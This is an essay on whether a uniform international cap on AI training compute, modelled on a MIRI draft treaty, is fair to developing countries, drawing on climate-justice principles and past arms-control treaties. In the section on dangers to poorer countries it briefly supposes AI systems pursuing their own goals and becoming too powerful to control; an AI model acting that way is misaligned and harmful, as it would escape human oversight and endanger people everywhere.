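Joining would keep the chip trade open, since the draft presumes approval for sales between members. But the Executive Council could limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth. A country that owns no chips has none to replace, so under that limit it would depend on getting a share of the growth.

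### What the 16-chip limit would mean for a university

The MIRI draft limits an undeclared site to 16 H100s. These cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices, and a good university or national laboratory could buy them with one large grant.

The limit is on computing capacity, so it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. A laboratory could own two standard eight-chip servers of H100s and stay within the limit, but a third in the same building would break it. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s exceeds the limit because it equals about 18 H100s. The draft sets a matching limit on memory, and its list of examples includes "every supercomputer", which would cover machines that a weather service or a physics institute uses.

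A laboratory above the limit could keep working under supervision. Its government would have to update a register of its chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved them. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Some small clusters might have to move to a larger data center, where their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider remote use overly onerous, since cloud customers already work that way.

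The move could even benefit a university with frequent power cuts. But the university would need a dependable connection to use its own machine, which might end up far away in a country with few data centers. It could also avoid the problem by renting chips from a monitored cloud company, though this would make it more dependent on foreign suppliers. The United States and China would fund the treaty's regular budget, so poor states would not have to pay for it.

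Much ordinary research would need no permission, because the draft exempts training runs below 10^22 FLOP. A common estimate of the FLOP in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads. With 20 tokens per parameter, a usual ratio for efficient training, a laboratory could train a new model of about nine billion parameters without permission. It could also adapt an existing model of 70 billion parameters to a new language with ten billion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Ten billion tokens is probably more text than most African languages have online.

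Adapting a model does not require much hardware either. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) describes a technique that cuts the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48 gigabytes, so that one chip is enough.

However, the 16-chip limit might fall. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible revision. They calculate that if training methods kept improving threefold a year, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds each year to maintain the same control over capabilities. It would drop to about five H100s after one year and fewer than two after two, at which point a single B200 would need a monitored site.

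The drafters want to ban research into better training methods partly to avoid this. The ban could hurt small laboratories more than the limit on chips would. A research group with few chips has a strong reason to look for ways to train good models with little computing power, which is the kind of discovery the treaty is meant to prevent. A doctoral student in Kampala could lose a promising topic without coming near the hardware limit.

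These burdens come from the MIRI draft's low thresholds. The higher license thresholds in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's plan would not apply to most university clusters.

### A say in the rules

Developing countries have the most influence in institutions whose decisions are not binding, such as the UN General Assembly. They are the majority there, and they helped put development on the AI agenda through two resolutions in 2024. A third, in August 2025, set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Cai and Guan find that developing countries have much less influence in the bodies that write technical standards, and the least in export control arrangements.

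The MIRI draft would continue this pattern. Its Executive Council could invite some other members to take part in debates and see sensitive information, but these members would have no vote. If the United States and China chose whom to invite, they would be more likely to invite India than Malawi.

Developing countries would need more than a vote. Cai and Guan argue that getting these countries onto a list of signatories is easy, but that real inclusion means being able to evaluate models, regulate purchases, build datasets and get computing power. The same applies to a cap. A government without its own experts could not judge whether a data center complied or whether it was safe to raise the limit, so it would have to trust someone else's inspectors even if it had a seat on the council.

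Unequal inspections would make that trust harder to build. The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centers. Large military powers would probably have more of these sites than Senegal would. Scher and colleagues concede that different procedures could weaken the agreement if states considered them unfair.

### Four groups of countries

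Cai and Guan reject treating the Global South as a single bloc and sort its states into four types by what each can do in AI and what its government wants from AI policy. The last column of the table applies their types to a compute cap.

| Type | Examples | Main aim | Likely concern about a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal | Better farming, health, education and public services | The price of chips and the rules for small clusters |
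| Rule-balancing | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia | Flexible regional guidelines | Inspections of data centers and limits on moving chips |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Their own computing power, models and rules | The training limit itself |
| External-embedding | Pacific island and Caribbean states | Ready-made rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Having no voice in decisions |

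The types are rough, and a country can fit two or move between them. India and the UAE are also middle powers with plans for very large data centers, so their interests in a training limit are closer to France's than to Fiji's. Cai and Guan expect the more capable countries to prioritize industry and global standards while the others ask for infrastructure and finance. They consider a lasting bloc unlikely and predict looser cooperation on specific issues, such as cheaper computing power, open models and data in local languages.

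Global South states have different interests, which matters when one government claims to speak for all of them, as China's often does. India or Brazil could cite other countries' poverty to win a looser training limit that only India or Brazil could use. A Pacific island state would gain more from cheap access to existing models, and it might not care whether the limit was 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP.

### What developing countries have said

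At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said, "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning". He argued that countries first need to be able to seize the technology's opportunities and take part in the AI economy. Chen (2026) reports in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* that delegates also warned that advanced computing could become concentrated in rich economies.

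Enkhbayar's argument is about timing. It would apply to a uniform cap imposed before Mongolia had an AI industry, though Chen does not report that Enkhbayar mentioned a cap. The argument is stronger against rules that burden users and small companies than against a limit on giant training runs, because a country can start an AI industry without such a run.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organization of developing countries, has published a similar complaint about access. In *The AI Race*, Uribe Terán (2025) warns that gaps in infrastructure, resources and technical skill could push developing countries to the margins as the United States and Europe diverge on regulation. The paper gives its author's view, not that of the member states. It quotes the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, who told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that computing power, talent, data and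 money are scarcest in the regions that most need help. Modi also called for common global standards, so he was not arguing against rules.

The paper does quote one speaker who came close to the lock-in objection, American Vice President J.D. Vance, who told the same summit that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He was defending light regulation in the United States, where most of the incumbents are, but a delegate from Ghana could make the same argument against a treaty that let American companies keep their old models.

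African governments talk much more about what AI could do for their economies than about its risks. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from ten African governments and the African Union, and the AI strategies of 13 countries. All 13 strategies heavily emphasised development, while six gave little attention to safety. Where governments did discuss risks, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They said very little about the dangers of frontier models or about a few companies and states gaining too much power. The Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the common attitude when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

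Iluobe and Selvan rated the documents by hand and left some out because of their language, so the ratings are approximate, but they still help predict how a negotiation would start. A government that rarely thinks about frontier risk has not rejected a cap, but it has little reason to accept inspections to prevent a danger it does not see.

Others object to the AI safety field's priorities. At a Brookings (2025) webinar, Brookings fellow Chinasa Okolo said that discussions of safety often prioritize Western perspectives and technical risk and neglect wider harms to society. A compute cap fits that description fairly well, since it could prevent a more dangerous model but would not fix an existing one that works badly in Yoruba or helps a government watch its critics.

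None of these statements is an objection to a numerical limit on training. Enkhbayar's comes closest, and the others are mainly about access to AI or about which risks deserve attention. A cap is also compatible with access, since a treaty could limit the largest training runs and leave the chip trade open.

### The case for strong limits

Some of the strongest arguments for controlling frontier AI come from African researchers. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) describes six dangers that would fall hardest on poorer countries if AI systems matched or surpassed people at economically valuable work.

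Global South countries could lose jobs if companies that moved telemarketing and computer services to countries with low wages bring the work home and automate it. Armed conflict could become deadlier, because foreign powers already supply drones and other weapons to the sides in wars such as Sudan's and could later supply AI weapons. Governments with weak courts could use AI to watch and silence opponents. Manipulation could be easier where people trust technology more and have had less schooling. Models trained mostly on Western text could displace local cultures. Finally, AI systems that pursue their own goals could kill very many people, which Abungu and colleagues call "particularly unjust" when the victims live in countries that neither built the technology nor got most of its benefits.

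National laws would offer limited protection against these dangers. People can get around a block on foreign AI services with a VPN, and the data centers that run the models may be in another country. When the paper came out in December 2024, its authors knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI. They want governments to influence highly capable AI while companies are still developing it, by forming coalitions that pressure those companies and Western states.

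The paper does not propose a compute cap, but a cap would act at the stage its authors care about. It would help most with the last danger, because it could stop companies from building systems too powerful to control. It would help less with the others, because a company could still replace a call center with a model trained before the cap, and a police force could still use one to track protesters.

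Their argument about culture counts against a low cap. They doubt that fine-tuning on local data can change a model's basic values much. If they are right, a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP that exempted old models would leave poorer countries dependent on models whose values others chose, and would bar those countries from training large replacements.

A poor state's best reason to oppose a cap may be that it wants to use better AI, even if it never builds any. Abungu, Malonza and Adan cite a report's argument that African countries should adopt AI because even a fraction of the growth projected for the United States and China would drastically reduce poverty. They worry that governments will support looser international rules if they think development depends on highly capable AI. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* describes a related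 belief, that safety measures delay adoption and keep these countries from AI's full benefits.

In *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, Wiaterek and Perlo call this choice between safety and innovation a false dichotomy. Iluobe and Selvan also reject the idea that safety is a luxury that can wait. They argue that disinformation and surveillance already do harm and that dependence on foreign technology is growing.

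For the near future, the evidence weighs against the opponents of a cap. The uses that Cai and Guan consider most urgent are early warnings for farmers, public health, education and digital identity. Existing models can help with much of this, and in many places the obstacle is a lack of electricity or internet access, which a cap on the next frontier model would not worsen. Over decades, a cap could do much more harm if more capable AI would have produced cheap medicines or new crops.

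### What they could bargain with

Abungu, Malonza and Adan argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil have more influence over frontier AI than most researchers assume. These countries can set conditions for training runs in data centers on their territory. They can regulate the work of rating a model's answers during training, much of which companies outsource to low-wage countries. They can also require risk assessments from local developers who fine-tune powerful open models.

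This leverage is uneven. A company can move a training run to another country, and developers increasingly use AI systems instead of people to rate answers. India has the talent and the market to make its rules matter, while Rwanda would need partners.

Poorer states have more power when they act together. Abungu and colleagues cite climate and patent negotiations in which these states won concessions from richer ones. They warn that excluding poorer states from AI negotiations would breed deep suspicion and could weaken support for any agreement. Governments might then relax their rules on data and labor to attract AI companies, and a developer that wanted to escape a cap would look for such a host. The MIRI draft would make it hard for a host outside the treaty to get new chips, but if a treaty limited training without restricting the chip trade, the host could buy them.

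## Is the same limit for everyone a fair limit?

China, France and Kenya would lose different things under a uniform cap, but all three could make the same moral argument. It has three premises:

1. The leaders gained their position when no limit on training existed.
2. A uniform cap denies followers the same path.
3. A rule that preserves an unearned advantage needs a justification, or else those who benefit from it owe the others a remedy.

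If the premises are true, a uniform cap needs a justification or a remedy. But this doesn't entitle anyone to train above the limit, and a good enough justification would fully answer the objection.

The leaders trained without a compute limit. A fixed cap that still allows research only delays followers, because better methods let them do more with the same compute, but a cap that falls as fast as methods improve stops them permanently.

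A leader would probably object to the word "unearned", since American companies raised the money, took the risks and did the research. But part of their lead comes from having started early. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how revenue from one generation of models pays for the hardware behind the next. Washington's chip controls also account for some of the lead over China. Even a company that fully earned its lead normally has to keep competing to hold it, whereas a cap would protect that lead by forbidding rivals to train anything as large. The argument needs only the narrower claim that no company earned that protection.

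### The ladder

The economist Ha-Joon Chang made a similar complaint about trade in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2003), a report for the think tank Foreign Policy In Focus. Chang argues that rich countries urge free trade on poor ones although nearly all of them protected their own industries while catching up. The title comes from Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist, who wrote that anyone who reaches the summit "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up".

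List was writing about Britain. British tariffs on manufactured goods averaged 45 to 55 percent in 1820 and had fallen to zero by 1875, when Britain had a long industrial lead. American tariffs were between 35 and 50 percent in every year that Chang lists from 1820 to 1931.

Chang's history shows that successful countries used tariffs, but it doesn't prove that tariffs made them successful. His table lists average tariffs in 1913 as 84 percent in Russia and 41 percent in Spain, but 13 percent in Germany, which was more industrialized than either. Irwin (2004), reviewing Chang's book of the same name, calls it a "provocative critique" of the standard advice to poor countries. The link between large training runs and capability is better established, so a country barred from large runs loses something that clearly works.

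The comparison favors a cap in two other ways. A tariff makes foreign goods more expensive, whereas a training run that goes badly enough could kill people who had nothing to do with it. And Britain gave up tariffs it no longer needed, while a uniform cap would make American companies forgo larger training runs that they still want.

### Six principles of fairness

Climate negotiators have faced a similar problem for decades. Rich countries industrialized without any limit on their emissions and then asked every country to restrain theirs. Six principles recur in arguments about that request, and each can be applied to compute.

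| Principle | What it requires | What it could mean for a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | The same rule applies to everyone. | One limit and one inspection procedure |
| Historical responsibility | Those who caused a problem and gained from it bear more of the cost of solving it. | Leaders pay more or give up their old models |
| Equal shares per person | Everyone has the same claim to a scarce common resource. | Populous countries may use more training compute |
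| Ability to pay | Those with the most resources contribute the most to a common effort. | Rich states pay for enforcement, whether or not they lead in AI |
| Need | Nobody has to give up necessities so that others can keep luxuries. | Basic services keep the chips and models they depend on |
| Consent | A rule needs the agreement of those it binds, given under fair conditions. | Followers help set the limit and decide when it changes |

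Equal treatment can be unfair despite its obvious appeal. In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), the philosopher Henry Shue imagines three people with yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, where the poorest needs $750 to survive. Each contributes a third to a common project. The richest pays ten times as much as the poorest and still has $6,000, while the poorest has $600 and is the only one left with too little to live on.

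A ban on large training runs takes nothing from a state that has no developers, so the limit itself doesn't place a heavier burden on those with fewer chips, but the cost of compliance can. Suppose that declaring and inspecting a site costs $75,000 a year. A laboratory with 24 H100s, worth about $750,000 at 2025 prices, would pay a tenth of its chips' value every year. A company with 100,000 H100s at one site would pay less than 1/40,000 of its chips' value.

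The countries with the most historical responsibility are usually also the most able to pay. McLaughlin, in a thesis on sharing the burdens of climate change, argues that ability to pay can stand in for historical responsibility. Caney (2009) thinks making polluters pay is an important but limited part of the answer, and also turns to ability to pay. In AI, the two principles assign different burdens to rich followers. The United Arab Emirates, for example, did little to create frontier risk but could easily afford to help pay for inspections.

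The principle of need comes from Shue's distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions. In the University of Edinburgh's account of a 2017 talk by Shue, subsistence emissions are those necessary to secure a basic right to subsistence, and luxury emissions are those beyond a minimally adequate level. Shue considers it morally unacceptable to ask poor people to give up the first so that affluent people can keep the second. According to *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, a later article, Shue drew the distinction in 1992 to defend people who could afford only fossil fuels and whom carbon markets might have priced out of energy altogether.

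A clinic that uses a small model to read X-rays has a claim based on need, unlike a company that wants a slightly better chatbot. But the clinic needs a model that works, however many FLOP went into training it. The later article similarly argues that clean power can now be as affordable as fossil fuel, so people can meet their energy needs without the carbon. If an existing model does the job, the clinic's need is a strong reason to let it keep its chips but a weak reason to permit a new training run of 10^25 FLOP.

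### Carbon budgets and training limits

Equal shares and historical responsibility seem natural in climate ethics because much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for a very long time, and warming depends on the accumulated total. The Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) describes a single budget for everyone, in which any unit one person emits is unavailable to everyone else. *Climatic Justice and Atmospheric Burdens*, which uses data from around 2011, puts emissions since 1750 at more than 1,200 billion tonnes and attributes over 70 percent of the carbon dioxide then in the atmosphere to developed states. If humanity can safely emit only a fixed amount, those states used part of the budget that India might have wanted.

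Past AI training runs did not use up a shared resource. When OpenAI trained GPT-4, it did not reduce the compute available to anyone in India, and the chips were free for other work the next day. McLaughlin understands historical responsibility for climate change as responsibility for overusing a shared resource. By that standard, the leaders in AI bear little responsibility for their past training runs.

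Dividing a global total into shares also works less well for compute than for carbon, because the danger depends mostly on the largest training runs. A hundred runs of 10^23 FLOP use as much arithmetic as one run of 10^25, but they produce a hundred fairly weak models. Suppose the world allowed itself 10^27 FLOP of training a year and divided it equally per person. India would get about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and Mongolia about 4 × 10^23. If any run above 10^25 FLOP is dangerous, India could cause a catastrophe without exceeding its fair share. A country that stays within a properly calculated carbon share does no such harm as long as others stay within theirs.

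The number of runs can still matter. If each run at the limit has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in 10,000, the risk is about 0.1 percent for ten runs and about 9.5 percent for a thousand. A treaty would then have to ration the runs, and countries would again have to decide what shares are fair. Without a ration, the country with the most chips would do most of the runs and create most of the risk. The MIRI draft's training article sets no quota on runs. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained below it to be safe with current methods.

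Leaders' research may also have left followers less room under the cap. It reduces the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model, so regulators have to set a lower cap for everyone. A follower that knows the new methods loses nothing, since it also gets more from each FLOP. But if the leader keeps its methods secret, regulators may set the cap with those methods in mind, and the follower has to comply using worse ones.

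Historical responsibility can also be justified without relying on a budget. Shue argues that when someone has taken unfair advantage of others "by imposing costs upon them without their consent", those others can demand that they take on extra burdens at least equal to that advantage. Shue rejects the excuse that nobody foresaw the harm, because people can be responsible for cleaning up a mess even when it would be unfair to punish them for it.

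AI companies can't claim they didn't know the risk, since several of the people who run them have warned of catastrophe for years. If there is even roughly a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, the race has imposed an enormous risk on people in Malawi, who never agreed to it and have received few of the profits. That is a good reason to make the leaders in the race pay for safety, but a poor one for letting followers take the same risk. If my neighbor has been storing dynamite in his cellar, I can demand that he pay to remove it, but I don't gain a right to store some in mine.

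### The same danger from anyone

Defenders of a uniform cap can reply that a dangerous model is equally dangerous no matter who trains it. Scher and colleagues write that "any actor building ASI [artificial superintelligence], anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone". If that is right, a looser limit for poor countries would endanger their own people along with everyone else.

The reply is most convincing about loss of control, because even a well-meaning developer could build a system that nobody can stop. It is less convincing about misuse. A government that wants AI for surveillance is more dangerous than a hospital with the same model, and Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. But that argument depends on how much one trusts each developer, so it would not support an equal cap, and the Chinese and US governments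 would rank developers very differently.

If the cap is justified because nobody knows how to control a model trained above it, it has to apply to the leaders too. Some proponents would let one international consortium exceed the cap, but an international staff would not make such a model any safer. The MIRI draft is stricter, though the head of its technical body could approve runs above 10^24 FLOP for safety tests, self-driving vehicles or medical technology, subject to an American or Chinese veto. An Indian laboratory with a medical project should then have the same chance of approval as an American one.

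The exemption for old models is harder to reconcile with the reply. Suppose a treaty lets an American company keep a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. An Indian developer could ask why it may not train a model with the same abilities, since the treaty apparently allows them.

There are decent reasons to treat an existing model differently from a new training run. People have used the old model for some time and know roughly what it does, while nobody can be sure what a new run will produce. Another owner also means another set of weights that someone could steal. But the uncertainty would shrink if the American company handed over its full training recipe and the Indian one repeated it under inspection. That would leave the risk of theft, which applies to the American copy too. I expect a negotiator from a follower state to press this point hard, because the leader would have to either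 share the recipe or admit that the exemption is a concession to its companies.

### Protection for followers too

A cap would also protect the states that object to it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare AI safety to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Nobody can exclude a country from the benefit, and one country's gain doesn't reduce another's. Poorer countries may gain more than rich ones. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* describes African countries as particularly vulnerable to harm from AI.

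Preventing an AI catastrophe is the kind of reason that could justify holding followers to the same cap as leaders, but its strength depends on the size of the risk. Shue compares a poor state in climate talks to a starving person whose neighbor wants him to stop looking for food and help mend a leaking roof, without offering him a meal. A government that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in 10,000 could see a compute cap the same way. At one in ten, the comparison fails because the catastrophe is among the most urgent problems any country has.

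Even a large shared benefit doesn't settle how to divide the burdens. Everyone in a building benefits from a fire alarm, but the tenants can still object if the landlord charges them for it and keeps the only key. Blomquist and colleagues similarly argue that a common interest in AI safety should not reduce the accountability of leading developers and states, and that safety rules should not perpetuate old inequities.

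### Unfair limits and unfair side effects

Shue's *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) divides climate justice into four questions: who pays to prevent warming, who pays to cope with the warming that still happens, what distribution of wealth would make the bargaining fair, and who may emit how much. For compute, the replies largely settle the last question, because if training runs above a certain size are too dangerous, nobody should do them. But that argument doesn't address the cost of enforcement, the models that already exist, or who takes part in the negotiations.

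The limit itself could still be unfair if negotiators chose it for reasons other than danger. They might set it just above what their own companies need and just below what a rival needs, or keep it after the danger has passed. Otherwise, most of the unfairness comes from side effects that a treaty could correct without letting anyone exceed the limit.

People disagree about how much these side effects should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* distinguishes isolationists, who would judge climate policy separately from poverty and trade, from integrationists, who would judge them together. An isolationist could call a limit of 10^25 FLOP for everyone fair. An integrationist would also consider who has the chips, the old models and the votes. Isolationists argue on practical grounds that negotiators who try to settle every injustice at once may settle nothing,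 which is a serious argument if the danger is close. But a cap directly affects the value of old models and the balance of power between states, so negotiators would have to deal with those effects even if they left global poverty to other talks.

The MIRI draft exempts poor states from paying into the regular budget, but owners of small clusters could still lose money if they had to move their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, which requires it to pay compensation. A treaty could promise compensation to owners elsewhere, such as a university in Kampala. Strict AI rules also require legal and technical staff that many developing countries lack, according to the United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide*.

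Grandfathering has a narrower meaning in climate policy than in the compute drafts. Knight (2012) defines it as the view that past emissions increase a country's entitlement to future ones. Most theorists dismiss it, although schemes such as the Kyoto Protocol and the EU's carbon market include a good deal of it. Their criticism only partly fits a compute cap, since the leaders would get no higher limit for new runs but would keep what they had already made, much as a country might keep its factories under a strict limit on smoke.

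The best defense of grandfathering is that heavy emitters face higher costs when they cut back. Hospitals and businesses that rely on an old model, including those in follower states, would likewise suffer if a treaty required it to be switched off. This is a good reason to keep the model running, but it doesn't show that the company should keep all the profits or be free to refuse foreign customers.

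The drafts are weakest on consent. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate the agreement. Additional countries are then "strongly encouraged" to join, and those that don't face export controls on high-end hardware. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names two options that might be politically easier than others. The United States could force other countries to halt first, or all countries could pause at the same time, though only a simultaneous pause would treat followers as equals.

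These plans would continue a familiar pattern. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that Western states and companies dominate AI rulemaking and often sideline other countries' priorities. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) warns that Global South countries may have to adopt standards they did little to shape and may lack the resources to enforce.

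Still, consent can't mean that each state is free to opt out, because a government that refuses the cap and trains a dangerous model imposes a risk on people elsewhere who haven't consented either. Followers can fairly demand a share in the decisions, including when the limit rises and who gets an exception. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which leading developers are responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models and the people affected have a right to supervise them. If the danger left no time to consult 190 governments, two or three powers could impose a cap that would lapse after a year unless a much wider group voted to renew it.

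## How did earlier treaties treat latecomers?

Earlier treaties between leaders and latecomers ranged from openly unequal limits to complete exemption for latecomers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan a smaller fleet than the United States or Britain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divided states by the date of their first nuclear test. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gave poorer countries more time to comply and, later, funding. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set no climate targets for them.

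| Treaty | Who was ahead | What each side had to do | What latecomers received | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Britain and the United States | All stopped building battleships, and Japan kept to 60 percent of American tonnage | A ban on new bases in much of the Pacific | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended in 1936 |
| NPT, 1968 | Five states with nuclear weapons | The others renounced the bomb and accepted inspections, and all promised to negotiate on disarmament | Civilian nuclear help | 191 parties, four nuclear states outside, no full disarmament |
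| Montreal, 1987 | Rich makers and users of ozone-depleting chemicals | All cut their use, rich countries first | A ten-year delay, then a fund | A nearly complete phase-out |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Industrialized countries | Rich countries cut emissions, and developing countries had no targets | Exemption and income from carbon credits | The United States stayed out, and world emissions rose |

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and each treaty's success or failure had causes besides its treatment of latecomers.

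### Battleships and the 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships and battlecruisers. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes invited the naval powers to Washington and proposed stopping construction for ten years and fixing the three fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. The historian Tadashi Nakatani reports in *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021) that the Japanese delegation put the actual strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5. By that count, freezing the fleets at their existing strengths would have been better for both Britain and Japan, because under the ratio Britain gave up its lead and Japan dropped from about 70 percent of the American fleet to 60.

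The ten percentage points Japan lost mattered because its navy calculated that it needed at least 70 percent of its opponent's strength to win a battle in the western Pacific. The US Navy's estimate was similar, so the American delegation insisted on 60 percent.

The Washington Naval Treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited the total tonnage of each fleet and the size of each ship. The United States and the British Empire were allowed 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. But the limit on each ship was the same for every country, and none could build a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons. The proposed compute caps resemble this second limit because they restrict the size of a training run, not the number of runs.

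The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also required the leaders to give up ships they already had. It named every capital ship that each country could keep, and the three largest powers had to sink, dismantle or disarm the rest. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites this list as a precedent for its ban on large AI training runs. The parallel is weak because the ban covers new runs and does not require anyone to delete old models.

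Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the ratio over his officers' protests to protect public finances and good relations with Washington. In return he got Article XIX, which barred the three powers from adding bases or fortifications on many Pacific islands. An American fleet would have to fight far from home without strong forward bases, which partly made up for Japan's lower tonnage. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, adds that American codebreakers were reading Japanese cables, which helped confirm what terms Tokyo would need to agree.

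The treaty worked well for about five years. The powers scrapped the ships and cut their naval budgets, although they kept competing in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Opposition to the treaty was growing inside Japan's navy, especially on the general staff, as *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) documents from naval records.

At a conference in London in 1930, Japan won the right to almost 70 percent of US tonnage in smaller warships overall. Its share in heavy cruisers was little more than 60 percent, but the United States agreed to finish its own slowly enough that Japan would have 72 percent in 1935. Hard-liners in the Japanese navy still considered the deal a humiliation. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to get it approved, and a gunman shot him six weeks later.

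By 1934 Japan wanted the same upper limit for all three navies. The others refused, and in December Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, described his government's aim as "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, replied that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, not equal armaments. Under Article XXIII, notice from one party ended the treaty for all parties two years later.

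Japan was thus asking for a uniform cap, the kind of limit that followers in AI might object to. But a cap on total tonnage counts old ships, so a follower can keep building until it matches the leader. A cap on new training runs that exempts old models can stop a follower before it catches up.

Historians give several reasons for the collapse besides the ratio. Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, recounts that Japan's ambassador in London traced the resentment to a 1924 US law excluding Japanese immigrants. The ambassador said his compatriots saw the same contempt in the naval ratio, but President Franklin Roosevelt called this a smoke screen. In Oh's view, Japan's leaders accepted a smaller navy to be recognized as a civilized great power, until the Depression discredited their whole policy. Dingman adds that by the mid-1930s governments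 saw building warships as a way to revive their economies, and that British and American leaders no longer thought the treaty essential.

The timing fits these explanations better than unfairness alone, since the ratio for capital ships never changed and Japan tolerated it for 12 years. But the ratio gave the treaty's opponents an obvious insult to campaign against.

The ratio also probably did not hurt Japan. Hamaguchi had warned that his country could not win an arms race, and American shipyards did outbuild Japan's during the war. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Japanese who lived through the defeat came to see the treaty years as a time when their country had prospered and gained relative strength.

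Governments could give up battleships more easily than they could give up AI, because battleships earned no revenue. Battleships also took years to build and nobody could copy one, so the drafters of the Washington Naval Treaty thought they could wait eight years before holding a conference on technical change. If AI methods kept improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 6,600-fold over eight years.

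### Nuclear weapons and the 1967 cut-off

When diplomats finished the NPT in 1968, five states had tested a nuclear weapon: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Article IX made that list permanent by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. China had first tested a little over two years before that date. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

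The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five members keep their nuclear weapons and build more, with no duty to accept inspections. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and must let international inspectors check their nuclear material. Under Article VI, every member also promises to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the article sets no deadline or penalty. Each of the five can veto amendments to the treaty.

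Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, latecomers agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of help with it, especially in poorer regions. Article V also offered them peaceful nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals, at a price that excluded research and development costs, but nobody ever supplied one.

India was the most prominent state to refuse the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968), a note by the ambassador who handled the talks, lists India's public objections that the treaty did not stop nuclear states from building more weapons, had no firm link to disarmament, would hamper civilian nuclear energy, and imposed inspections only on states without the bomb. During the negotiations, India had called the American plan to sell peaceful nuclear explosions as a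 service "atomic apartheid".

Indian officials reasoned differently in private, according to *NPT@50*, an archival study by IDSA, a defense institute in New Delhi. They had decided against signing before they saw the final American and Soviet draft. Husain advised against proposing amendments, because a state that proposes terms may seem committed to accepting them. He also thought it would be hard to defend putting disarmament into a treaty about the spread of weapons, but recommended that India keep arguing for it to justify refusing to sign. A committee of senior officials wanted the delegation to vote for stronger disarmament terms and then call those terms inadequate. Haksar (1968), in *Instructions to India’s Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, told the prime minister that India should judge the treaty "in terms of our own interests". India wanted to keep the option of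 building a bomb, partly because China already had one.

The archives do not refute India's public objections, since the treaty did impose inspections on one group only. But better terms would probably not have won India's signature. In any negotiation, a government that raises equity objections is more likely to sign if it proposes specific changes than if it only lists faults. India's private interest was also that of a latecomer, because the cut-off date made a hostile neighbor a recognized nuclear-weapon state and excluded India.

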